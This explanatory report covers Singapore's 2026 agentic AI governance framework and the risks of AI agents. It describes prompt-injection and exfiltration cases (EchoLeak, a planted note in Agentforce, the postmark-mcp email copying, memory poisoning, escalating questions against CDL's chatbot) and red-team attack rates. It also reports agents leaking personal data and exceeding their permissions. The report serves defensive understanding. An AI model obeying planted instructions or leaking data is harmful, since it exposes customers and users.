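# Risks of autonomous AI agents in Singapore's January 2026 governance framework

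## What did Singapore publish, and which risks does it name?

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is a set of voluntary guidelines for organisations that deploy AI agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that regulates telecommunications and media and promotes the country's digital industries, issued Version 1.0 on 22 January 2026 and Version 1.5 on 20 May, followed by a further update on 5 June. An AI agent here is software built on a language model that plans and takes actions over several steps to reach a goal set by a user. Examples include a coding assistant that writes a program, runs the tests and fixes any failures, and a customer-service system that can look up an order and refund it. Traditional AI predicts, scores or classifies, and leaves the action to a person or to fixed software. For example, a bank's fraud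 model flags a suspicious transfer, and a clerk decides whether to block it.

### Origin and legal status

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In its launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) called it the first framework in the world to include a comprehensive guide for enterprises on deploying agents responsibly. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) traces it to a general AI governance framework from January 2019, which the government revised in January 2020, and a separate framework for generative AI from May 2024.

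The framework is meant for deployers, meaning organisations that use an agent, whether they built it or bought it. Teo also hoped to reach smaller companies without the know-how to set up agents themselves, and foreign providers with clients in Singapore. The framework does not cover private individuals, for whom the authorities issued separate advice in November 2026. Lee (2026), in *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*, reported their advice that people with personal agents should connect only the apps they need, restrict access to sensitive accounts, and require the agent to ask before it deletes or shares a file.

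Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Singapore has no statute specifically on AI, so that accountability comes from general law. In an October 2025 parliamentary answer, published in the Workers' Party's *Written Answers to WP's Oral Questions and Written Questions* (2025), Teo pointed to the Personal Data Protection Act, the Workplace Fairness Act, the Broadcasting Act, and sector guidelines for healthcare, finance and the legal profession. For example, a company that ignores the framework still has to answer under data protection law if its agent leaks customer records.

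Teo added in that answer that the government was reviewing how to adapt its existing rules to the greater autonomy of agents. Almost a year later, on 7 October 2026, Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How told Parliament nearly the same thing, according to Elysia Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026). His statement was prompted by an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian national healthcare database. A day earlier, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported Teo as saying that the government was studying tighter safeguards for high-risk uses. The review was still open in October 2026, and firmer rules may follow.

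Teo has acknowledged the framework's limits. At the launch she told reporters that it was "still not as fully fleshed out as we would like it to be", according to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents*, a reprint of a Straits Times report. She published it anyway because organisations were still designing their agent systems, and she thought it better to state some expectations than none. A month later Teo (2026), in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, described the framework as "not a complete solution". In July she said that the errors and safety issues of agents are "honestly not completely well understood", as Young (2026) reported in *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*.

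IMDA calls both versions "a living document" and asks readers whether any risks are missing. It compiled Version 1.0 from current practices at government agencies and leading companies, so its risks are best read as an early list from practitioners. IMDA did not derive them from incident statistics, which barely existed at the time.

### The parts of an agent

IMDA acknowledges in Version 1.0 that there is no consensus on what defines an agent, so it describes an agent by its parts. An ordinary chatbot may also have the first three. The language model interprets requests and produces responses. The instructions set out the agent's role and limits in natural language. The memory stores information from earlier conversations or outside sources that the model can use.

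Three further parts turn such an application into an agent. Planning is the model's ability to produce a series of steps for a task. A tool is a function the agent can call to read from or act on another system, such as a database query or a bank transfer. A protocol is a standard way for agents to communicate with tools or other agents. IMDA's two examples are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced to connect agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent Protocol, which connects agents to one another.

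Suppose a clinic deploys an agent to manage its bookings, and a patient writes asking to move a scan to the following week. The agent's instructions limit it to handling appointments. Its memory may hold the patient's preference for mornings. The model plans to find the booking, look for free slots, choose one, change the entry and send a confirmation. Every step except choosing a slot needs a tool, and the agent may reach the clinic's calendar through MCP.

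The language model in an agent can only produce text. To call a tool, it writes the name of a function and its inputs. Ordinary software then runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. A patient may notice a wrong date in a chatbot's answer, but the same error in a tool call gives the clinic a wrong booking.

The model also reads whatever a tool returns, such as a web page, an email or a database entry, alongside its instructions, and it may fail to tell the two apart. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as instructions, often because an attacker planted it there.

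Organisations can also link several agents into a multi-agent system, in which the agents pass work or information to one another. IMDA notes in Version 1.5 that one agent can serve as a tool for another, as when a supervising agent calls a specialist agent.

Version 1.5 adds two parts to Version 1.0's description of an agent. The first is controls, which are limits on what the agent can see or change, guardrails that check its behaviour before, during or after an action, and requirements for human approval. The second is logging and monitoring, which records the agent's actions and decisions so that people can find faults and assign responsibility. IMDA had recommended measures of both kinds in January, but it now treats them as something agents usually have.

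### Action-space and autonomy

Two agents with identical parts may differ greatly in what they can do. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is the degree to which it decides for itself when and how to act.

An agent's action-space depends partly on which systems its tools can reach. Some tools work only in a sandbox, a sealed environment that keeps them from affecting other systems, while others can reach the organisation's internal databases or services run by outsiders. Action-space also depends on whether the agent can only read data, such as the records in a customer database, or can also change and erase it. Computer-use agents have the widest action-space. They operate a screen and a browser as a person would, so they do not need a purpose-built tool for each action, and IMDA observes in Version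 1.0 that this significantly increases what they can access and do. The standard remedy for an overly wide action-space is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. IMDA's example is a coding assistant, which may not need web search if it already has up-to-date software documentation.

Autonomy depends on the instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent that must follow a detailed standard operating procedure has few decisions to make, while one with orders to use its own judgement can define the whole workflow. For human involvement IMDA sets out four levels in Version 1.0 and keeps them in Version 1.5:

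- Agent proposes, human operates: a person approves every step.
- Agent and human collaborate: the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as before it writes to a database or makes a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
- Agent operates, human approves: the agent works alone and stops for approval only when a step is critical or something has failed, for instance before it deletes a database or pays out more than a preset sum.
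- Agent operates, human observes: the agent needs no approval while it works, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

A checkpoint is a point in a task at which the agent must obtain human approval. The two middle levels are similar but require approval for different actions. For example, a person must approve every payment when the agent and human collaborate, but only large payments when the agent operates and the human approves. Deployers have a reason to reduce the number of checkpoints, and IMDA accepts that continuous oversight of every workflow "becomes impractical at scale". People reviewing the agent's work at the remaining checkpoints may be affected by automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has been reliable.

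An agent's action-space and autonomy can vary independently, as IMDA illustrates in Version 1.5 with a software engineering agent. With a small action-space and little autonomy, the agent can list the files in a directory but must ask before opening one. With a small action-space and more autonomy, it can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but cannot change anything or access external systems. With a large action-space and little autonomy, it can browse the web and modify files, but only with human approval at each step or under a fixed procedure. With a large action-space and high autonomy, it can browse the web and write, test and deploy code independently.

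### The five harmful outcomes

IMDA says the underlying faults are familiar, because agents inherit the weaknesses of ordinary software and of language models, including hallucination (false but plausible output). With agents, however, these faults can lead to actions. IMDA lists five kinds of harmful outcome in Version 1.0.

| Outcome | What it covers | IMDA's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions | The agent takes an incorrect action | Fixing an appointment on the wrong date, which may affect a patient's health; producing flawed code that leads to exploited security vulnerabilities |
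| Unauthorised actions | The agent acts outside its permitted scope or authority | Going ahead without the human approval that a company policy or standard operating procedure requires |
| Biased or unfair actions | The agent's actions lead to unfair outcomes, especially between demographic groups | Biased selection of vendors, disbursement of grants or hiring |
| Data breaches | The agent's actions expose or manipulate sensitive data | Revealing customer details, trade secrets or internal communications, either because an attacker exploits the agent or because the agent fails to recognise the data as sensitive |
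| Disruption to connected systems | A compromised or malfunctioning agent disrupts other systems | Deleting a production codebase, the code behind a live service; overwhelming external systems with requests |

The five categories overlap because error, lack of authority and bias describe what is wrong with an action, while data breach and disruption describe the damage it does. For example, an agent that deletes a production codebase without asking has exceeded its authority, disrupted a connected system and very likely made a mistake. IMDA does not rank the categories or estimate how often each occurs.

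Erroneous and unauthorised actions are still worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. Tighter permissions could stop an agent from acting outside its task, but they would not stop the booking agent from picking the wrong date, since the clinic permits it to book appointments.

### Where "unauthorised payments" and "personal data theft" come from

Popular accounts of the framework often give a shorter list of risks, which comes from the first sentence of a Straits Times report that The Star reprinted. The reporter attributed "potential unauthorised payments and personal data theft" to AI systems that can act on their own and take their data from "multiple databases". This is the newspaper's wording. The closest official wording is in the launch statement, where MDDI wrote that agents may have access to sensitive data and the ability to change their environment, for instance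 by "updating a customer database or making a payment", and that this introduces risks such as "unauthorised or erroneous actions". The reporter seems to have combined the payment example with the word "unauthorised".

The newspaper's phrase is fair as journalism, but it shifts the meaning. Version 1.0 mentions payments as an example of what an agent can do and among the irreversible actions for which IMDA suggests human approval, not as a category of risk. The phrase also leaves out erroneous actions. An agent that pays a stranger without permission has taken an unauthorised action, but one that pays the right supplier ten times the right amount may have stayed within its permissions, in which case its action is erroneous.

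IMDA's category of data breach is broader than theft. It also covers an agent disclosing sensitive data unprompted because it did not recognise the data as sensitive. The data can include trade secrets and internal communications as well as personal information.

IMDA considers how sensitive the data are, whether the agent can alter them, and whether it has access to external systems, but not how many databases the agent uses. An agent with access to one database of patient records would give a deployer more cause for concern than one that consults ten public databases.

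### What Version 1.5 added

IMDA released the new version at ATxSummit, a technology conference in Singapore (MLex, *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit*, 2026). It incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies and keeps the five outcomes with small changes in wording. Unauthorised actions now include bypassing an explicit human instruction to seek approval. Under data breaches, IMDA adds that agents "can not only leak but also wrongly modify data".

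The main addition to the risks is a section on systemic and multi-agent risks, which covers how fast agents act, mistakes that grow from one step to the next, and agents that work at cross purposes. IMDA also added system complexity and reliance on outside providers as factors for rating an agent. Other additions include more practices against automation bias, guidance on choosing between types of control, and newer protocols for agents that buy and sell.

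Much of the rest consists of case studies from companies such as Google, Tencent, Workday and the bank OCBC. IMDA contributed one on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent that people use through chat applications such as Telegram and Slack. IMDA advises organisations not to deploy OpenClaw in its default form in mission-critical environments, including systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions.

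In January, MDDI said that IMDA was working on separate guidance for testing agents. On 14 October 2026, IMDA announced a starter kit, which it prepared in consultation with government agencies and more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents. According to Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, the kit covers whether an agent's result was right and how the agent reached it: which tools it used, what information it accessed, what it decided, and whether it kept to its permissions.

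## Why does access to data combined with the power to act create new risks?

An agent that can both read sensitive records and act on other systems can turn a single mistake into a payment or a leak before anyone notices. IMDA calls these two abilities "double-edged swords" in Version 1.0 of the framework.

### One refund request, three systems

A customer, Ms Tan, buys a S$40 kettle and a S$400 coffee machine in one order. The kettle leaks, and she writes to ask for a refund. The retailer could handle her message with a fraud model, a chatbot or an agent.

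The fraud model is traditional AI. The retailer's software gives it a fixed set of figures, such as the amount, the age of the account and the number of earlier refunds, and it returns a score for a clerk to consider. The chatbot drafts a reply from Ms Tan's message, the refund policy and any order details an employee has pasted in. The agent looks up her customer, order and payment records itself, works out what she is owed, pays it and emails her to confirm.

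| System | What it can see | What it can change | Who stands between its error and the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud model | A fixed set of figures about the request | Nothing; it returns a score | The clerk who decides on the refund |
| Chatbot | The message, the policy and the details an employee supplies | Nothing; it drafts text | The employee who checks and sends the reply |
| Agent | The message and the customer, order and payment records | The retailer's bank balance and records, and what the customer has in writing | Nobody, unless the retailer has added a checkpoint or a fixed limit |

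Suppose each system takes the kettle's price to be S$400, which is the price of the coffee machine. The fraud model gives the request a higher score, so the clerk opens the file and finds a S$40 kettle. The chatbot's draft promises S$400, and the employee corrects it. The agent pays S$400 and confirms the amount by email, so the retailer has to ask Ms Tan for S$360 back.

These differences depend on how the retailer has connected each system. If its software automatically refuses every request above a certain fraud score, no clerk can correct the model's mistakes about honest customers. If the chatbot writes to customers directly, no employee can catch a false promise before it is sent. An agent that needs a clerk's approval before it pays is not much more dangerous than the chatbot. But retailers normally buy agents to avoid having employees handle each request, so wide access, the power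 to act and the lack of a reviewer tend to occur together.

### How Singapore's 2020 framework rated AI decisions

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) had systems like the fraud model in mind when it published the new framework's predecessor in 2020. The 2020 framework defined AI as technologies that produce "an output or decision", such as a prediction, recommendation or classification.

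To settle how much oversight a decision needed, a company placed it on a two-by-two matrix, with the probability of harm on one axis and the severity on the other. It then chose a position for the human:

- In the loop: the AI only recommends, and nothing happens until a person acts. A doctor may use AI to identify possible diagnoses but makes the final decision.
- Over the loop: a person supervises and can take control, as a driver can with a navigation system.
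- Out of the loop: the AI has full control, and nobody can override it.

One of PDPC's worked examples also involves a retailer, an online shop that wants to recommend food products automatically based on what customers have browsed and bought. A wrong recommendation does little harm because customers still decide whether to buy, so the shop can leave its staff out of the loop. The ride-hailing company Grab reached the same conclusion for assigning drivers. It had to make over 5,000 assignments a minute, too many for people to review, and a poor one rarely endangered anybody. DBS Bank was more cautious with its anti-money-laundering model, letting it assess transactions but keeping a human over the loop, according to Computer Weekly.

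The refund agent fits this matrix badly. A company using the matrix rates one decision at a time, but the agent makes several decisions for a single request: which records to open, whether the claim is valid, how much to pay, to which card, and what to write. Choosing the wrong card is much more serious than wording the email badly. The matrix also measures harm to the person or organisation the decision is about. If an attacker tricks the refund agent into emailing out payment records, most of the victims are customers who never asked for a refund.

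PDPC had already noted that certain risks appear only at group level, as when many investors follow the same stock-recommendation algorithm. In a footnote, it suggested that companies also consider whether a harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible, for example in high-speed trading. In 2026, IMDA kept the two axes, calling them likelihood and impact, and moved reversibility from the footnote to its main list of factors. The larger change is that deployers now also rate what the agent can access, including sensitive data and external systems.

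### How the combination does harm

Combining records that are harmless on their own can create a danger. The retailer's customer file contains Ms Tan's address. Her order history includes a S$6,000 watch from last week. A delivery note asks couriers to come after seven because the flat is empty until then. A burglar would need all three, and the refund agent may have all three in its context (the text the model processes at one time). An employee with the same access could also combine the records, but would need a reason to look for them, whereas the agent collects them routinely.

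The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of sources. With s sources there are s(s − 1)/2 pairs, so four sources form six pairs and ten form 45. IMDA's risk factors do not cover whether data become more sensitive when combined, so the newspaper phrase about "multiple databases" points to a real gap. In 2020, PDPC recommended collecting data from a variety of reliable sources to reduce the risk of bias. That was sound advice for training a model that returns only a score, but an agent can pass on the records themselves.

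Write access, which lets an agent change data as well as read it, adds a different kind of harm. IMDA points out in Version 1.5 that an agent that can only read a database cannot damage it. With write access, the refund agent could overwrite Ms Tan's address or mark the wrong order as returned. The retailer can correct such entries if it notices them, but other changes are harder to undo, and an agent cannot recall an email sent to an outsider. IMDA also warns of changes that trigger further obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

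An attacker can also use an agent's write access to conceal a theft. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, imagines an email that asks a personal assistant agent to forward its owner's password-reset messages and then delete them. Forwarding the messages is enough to steal them, but deleting them makes the owner less likely to notice.

An agent may also use a single set of permissions to serve many users. Any customer may ask for a refund, so the agent needs permission to read every customer's orders. When Ms Tan writes in, the agent logs in to the order database with credentials that also cover the orders of another customer, Mr Lim. The database will release either customer's orders, and only the model's output determines which ones the agent requests. IMDA acknowledges in Version 1.0 that current authentication systems typically assume a single individual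 and have difficulty with agents that act for several people with different permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions are authorised, so security teams must verify on whose behalf an agent acts.

IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. The rule works well for an employee with an assistant agent. It is harder to apply to the refund agent, because customers have no permissions in the retailer's databases. The retailer would have to build a substitute, such as software that attaches Ms Tan's customer number to every query and returns only her records.

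The refund agent must also read customers' complaints, which enter the same context as the payment records and may contain prompt injections. The fraud model takes in only figures, so customers can't give it instructions. The chatbot is vulnerable to prompt injection, but the employee would probably notice a strange draft. In Version 1.5, IMDA adds that persistent memory makes an agent with access to sensitive data riskier, because the agent can store the data from one session to the next. The refund agent might then still have Mr Lim's card details when a malicious complaint arrives a week later.

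Finally, IMDA warns in Version 1.5 that agents make decisions so quickly that oversight mechanisms struggle to stop unauthorised actions in time. If the refund agent handles 200 requests an hour and a supervisor first samples its work after eight hours, a misreading of the refund policy could affect up to 1,600 requests. Grab's system was far faster than that in 2020, but a poor driver assignment usually delayed a passenger by a few minutes, whereas the retailer may never recover a refund it has paid by mistake.

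### Counting the ways out

The risk of a leak depends partly on how many routes data can take out. An agent that can read s data sources and has o outgoing channels has s × o routes, because data from any source can leave through any channel. Suppose the refund agent reads customer records, order records, payment records and staff notes, and can send data through email, the reference field of a payment and a courier's booking form. It then has 4 × 3 = 12 routes. Adding a web search tool that sends its queries to an outside company would create four more routes. Adding a fifth data source instead would create three.

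The fraud model is relatively safe because it has no outgoing channel of its own. In the formula, o is zero, so the number of routes is also zero, however many sources feed into the score. The same is true of a chatbot whose drafts only an employee can send.

The routes are not equally dangerous, and the count does not measure how likely anyone is to use them. An attacker would much rather send data in an email to any address than in a payment reference that only the customer and the bank can read. The true value of o is also hard to know. Willison calls the ways in which a tool could send out private data "almost limitless". Any tool that can make a web request, even just to load an image, can put stolen data in the web address it requests. A link for the user to click works too. He had seen this kind of attack in products including ChatGPT and Google Bard in 2023 and Slack in 2024. A chatbot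 that displays images may therefore have an outgoing channel that its owner never counted.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An agent's ability to send data out matters most when somebody can make the agent use it, which exposure to untrusted content can allow. Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He says an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines all three. The refund agent does, since it reads payment records, reads complaints from strangers and sends email.

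Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. When researchers reported such flaws, vendors usually fixed them by blocking the outgoing channel. But Willison warns that vendors cannot protect users who combine tools from different sources, which he says MCP encourages. Sometimes a single tool provides all three. The official MCP server for GitHub, a code-sharing platform, could read public issue reports, which anyone can file. It could also read private code and publish what it found in a pull request, a proposed change to a project.

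As Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges, the trifecta covers only the theft of data. A fraudster who uses a prompt injection to obtain a refund for a working kettle has taken money without extracting any private data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which IMDA lists as further reading in the annex to both versions, covers such cases by broadening the third condition. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

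- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state, meaning that it can alter data or systems, or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not operate autonomously, and Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. An agent may also change which properties it has during a session. For example, it could browse the internet first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

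The rule leaves the retailer with awkward choices for its refund agent. It cannot remove property B, because an agent without order records cannot settle a refund. It could remove property A by replacing the written complaint with a form of fixed choices, but then customers could not explain an unusual problem. Or it could restrict property C by having a clerk confirm every payment and email, which would make the agent safer but undo much of the saving. Meta uses this kind of confirmation in its example of a travel assistant, which searches the web and holds private details but asks the user before it makes a reservation or pays a deposit.

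Willison liked the rule but found a flaw. Meta had labelled every pair of properties "safe" in its original diagram, yet an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that matter little, such as files in a sandbox. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's answer is reasonable, but it means the rule works only if the deployer has correctly identified which systems are sensitive.

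The larger omission is harm that occurs without an attacker. Meta states that its rule does not protect against agent mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, and that a compliant design can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. A refund agent that accepts only fixed-choice forms would satisfy the rule but could still refund S$400 for a S$40 kettle. Both rules do little to prevent erroneous or biased actions, two of the five outcomes that IMDA lists. Both also classify private data only as present or absent, so an agent with one customer's address counts the same as an agent with all of the retailer's records.

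### Are the risks familiar or new?

In the executive summary of Version 1.0, IMDA writes that agents bring "new risks", and a few pages later that "the risks themselves are familiar". Both statements remain in Version 1.5. IMDA reconciles them by treating an agent's new components, such as planning and tools, as new places where inherited faults can appear.

This explanation works well for most of the inherited faults. A software flaw in the payment tool is an ordinary bug that ordinary testing can find. Hallucination is the same fault in a chatbot and in an agent, although the agent may pay the invented figure or try to call a tool that does not exist. A biased agent may refuse refunds to some groups of customers, whereas a biased chatbot would only write to them differently. Data leakage changes somewhat more in an agent. IMDA observes in Version 1.5 that agents generally have greater access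 to data than language models on their own.

Older evidence also suggests that the risks are not new. Companies were letting AI act without human approval well before language-model agents existed. In 2020, PDPC described models inside applications that "trigger actions", such as an airline optimising its schedule with no human in the loop. Most of the remedies for agents are also old, including least privilege, sandboxes and activity logs, which are standard practice in computer security. A retailer that already applies them strictly has much of what it needs.

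Prompt injection is the best argument for calling the risks new. IMDA presents it as an inherited fault alongside SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form field, such as the address, and a badly written program runs it. Both come from mixing trusted and untrusted text, which is why Willison says he named prompt injection after SQL injection. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command, but a language model receives everything as one stream of text.

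The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers the comparison misleading for this reason. According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the agency thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way programmers can prevent SQL injection. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a system that an attacker induces to use its own authority for the attacker's benefit. The refund agent would be one if a complaint caused it to email out Mr Lim's records, since the agent has permission to read them and the attacker does not. Confused deputies are a familiar problem in computer security, but the news site The Record noted that the traditional fixes do not apply to language models.

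It is fair to call these faults "familiar", but a deployer could take that to mean existing defences are sufficient, which is largely true for software flaws but not for prompt injection. Access control is also familiar, but IMDA points out that current systems usually fix permissions in advance, while agents in complex settings need permissions that change with the context and the task.

The NCSC advises reducing the likelihood and impact of prompt injection instead of hoping for a complete fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. The retailer could follow this advice by building the payment tool so that it refunds only the card used for the purchase, and never more than the price of the returned item. A malicious complaint might still get its writer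 an undeserved S$40, but it could not send Mr Lim's money to a stranger.

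## How could an agent expose or alter personal data?

A payment tool that refunds only the original card would protect the retailer's money, but it would not stop the refund agent from emailing Mr Lim's order history to a stranger. IMDA names two causes of data breaches, an attacker who exploits the agent and an agent that fails to recognise data as sensitive. Deployers have to plan for both, because a filter that catches an attacker's messages does not stop an agent from leaking data while carrying out a legitimate request.

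### Why prompt injection works

A language model receives all its text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For the refund agent, the sequence starts with the retailer's instructions, followed by the customer's message and then each result the agent's tools return. The surrounding software marks where each part begins and where it came from. But those markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned in training to give some parts more weight than others. It usually follows the retailer's instructions and ignores commands in a complaint, but nothing guarantees this.

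A fraudster could send an AI agent a complaint containing a paragraph that looks like a note from head office and asks for another customer's records. If the model treats the paragraph as an instruction, it requests the records from the order database and emails them to the fraudster. The fraudster needs no password because the agent has the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Neither the database nor the mail server detects a break-in, because both receive ordinary requests from the agent.

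An attacker who writes to the agent directly, as here, is using direct prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves instructions somewhere the agent will read them while working for someone else. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this "agent hijacking" and lists emails, websites and code repositories among the places where attackers can plant instructions. The victim of an indirect attack is often the agent's own user, who has done nothing unusual and may not notice it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a March 2026 paper, points out that users tend to see only an agent's final response, so a hijacked agent can do harm and still return a normal answer.

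In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. Copilot might later retrieve that email alongside internal documents and pass information from those documents to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

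Telling a model to ignore planted instructions gives only partial protection. The security vendor Reco tested an agent on Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for sales and customer records, using Anthropic's Fable model. The agent's instructions told it to treat the contents of records as passive data and to flag any commands in them. Reco planted a fake internal note in one record, and the agent looked up an unrelated company's deals, which the user had not asked about. This was a vendor's demonstration, and no customer lost data. It is still a useful warning because the rule against following planted text was only more text in the same input.

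### How often attacks succeed

Public competitions give the broadest evidence. In a 2025 contest run by the security company Gray Swan, participants attacked 22 models in 44 realistic scenarios. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time on average, and every model failed at least once in every category. In one case, an agent opened another patient's record and revealed her weight and diagnoses.

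Gray Swan made its next contest harder by requiring participants to hijack the agent and also hide this from the user. Dziemian (2026) reported in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that "no model came out clean".

Newer models do much better. The table shows results from Anthropic's system cards, the test reports that accompany its models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, come from VentureBeat, and those for the later models come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

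| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, up to 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, up to 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, up to 15 attempts | 2.8% |
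| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, up to 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |

Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic called its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but failed in more than half of cases on a graphical interface, even with safeguards. A deployer who relied on the coding result alone would badly underestimate the risk from an agent that operates a screen.

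Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, at least one of n attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 17.8% per attempt, 15 attempts would give a 95% chance, and 200 would make success practically certain. The measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so the attempts were not independent. Some attacks worked quickly, while others failed every time. A low rate for a single attempt is therefore a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, such as a fraudster who sends a retailer many complaints.

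The zero for Opus 5 is impressive, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out occasional failures. Even if they were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would be consistent with zero successes at 95% confidence. Real attackers also adapt to the defences they meet. The result applies to Anthropic's own browser software, so other agents built on the same model may do worse. Like the NCSC, OpenAI accepted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The 2026 figures make the problem look much smaller than it did a year earlier, but still too large for a company to rely on the model alone when its agent can access every customer's records.

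### Untrusted servers and stored memories

An attacker can also steal data without misleading the model. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, which are programs often written by outsiders. IMDA warns in Version 1.5 that such a server may contain code that secretly sends out the user's data. Version 1.0 included the same warning, as shown in a summary on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Even if the agent chooses the right tool and gives it the right inputs, the server can copy whatever passes through it.

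This happened with postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that a new version sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's address. Earlier versions had worked normally. The real Postmark email service had no connection with the package. If the refund agent had used it, the developer would have received a copy of every customer's confirmation, and the agent's record would have shown only correctly addressed emails.

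IMDA recommends in Version 1.5 that agents connect only to servers on a trusted list. A company that had approved postmark-mcp based on its early versions would have had the harmful version on its list. Approval has to apply to a particular version, and somebody has to check each update.

Persistent memory can store malicious instructions as well as sensitive data. An attacker can plant an instruction in one session, which the agent saves as if it were a fact about the customer and follows later when it handles something valuable. IMDA calls this memory poisoning and lists it among its concerns about the OpenClaw assistant. A retailer that checks only the latest message for planted instructions would miss an instruction already saved in memory.

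### One user's agent, another user's records

An agent can expose data to a legitimate user who asks for more than they are allowed to see. City Developments Limited (CDL), a Singapore property group, identified this as a key risk of the internal chatbot its managers use to look up figures on its properties, hotels and finances. A supervising agent checks each user's role and passes the question to a specialist agent for the relevant part of the business. Users without access to that part should not receive any of its data.

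Knovel Engineering, a Singapore AI consultancy, tested the system with seven user accounts across four business domains. Its testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked questions that gradually moved towards forbidden data. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. They also offered partly correct information to see whether the chatbot would correct it.

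The chatbot generally refused direct requests, and it also refused an indirect question at the start of a conversation. But it answered the same indirect question when a tester asked several legitimate questions first. Neither a long conversation nor indirect wording was enough alone. Sometimes the chatbot confirmed or corrected a restricted figure instead of refusing to discuss it.

These were business figures, and Knovel did not publish how many of its tests failed, so the exercise gives no leak rate for personal data. But a system holding salaries or medical records would have the same weakness. CDL's rule was simple, but the supervising agent had to work out which part of the business a question concerned before applying it. If the model misreads an indirect question, it may apply the rule to the wrong part of the business. When a database checks the user's own permissions on every query,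 the check does not depend on how the user phrases the question.

Knovel's retest confirmed that CDL had closed the gap. However, the repair also made the chatbot refuse to explain how it had reached its answers, which it had previously done well.

### Leaks without an attacker

At an event on 14 October 2026, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described an agent that was handling a sale on an online marketplace. It gave the buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Sellers often give their address to buyers who are coming to collect something, so the agent's error was disclosing it without asking this seller. A filter for passwords and card numbers would not have blocked the message.

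Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), GovTech and IMDA saw a related problem when they tested computer-use agents with Google. The trial began in August 2025 and ran for about four months, according to CSA's *AI Agents* (2026). The agents checked government websites for faults, tested the safety of chatbots, and helped people apply for social assistance.

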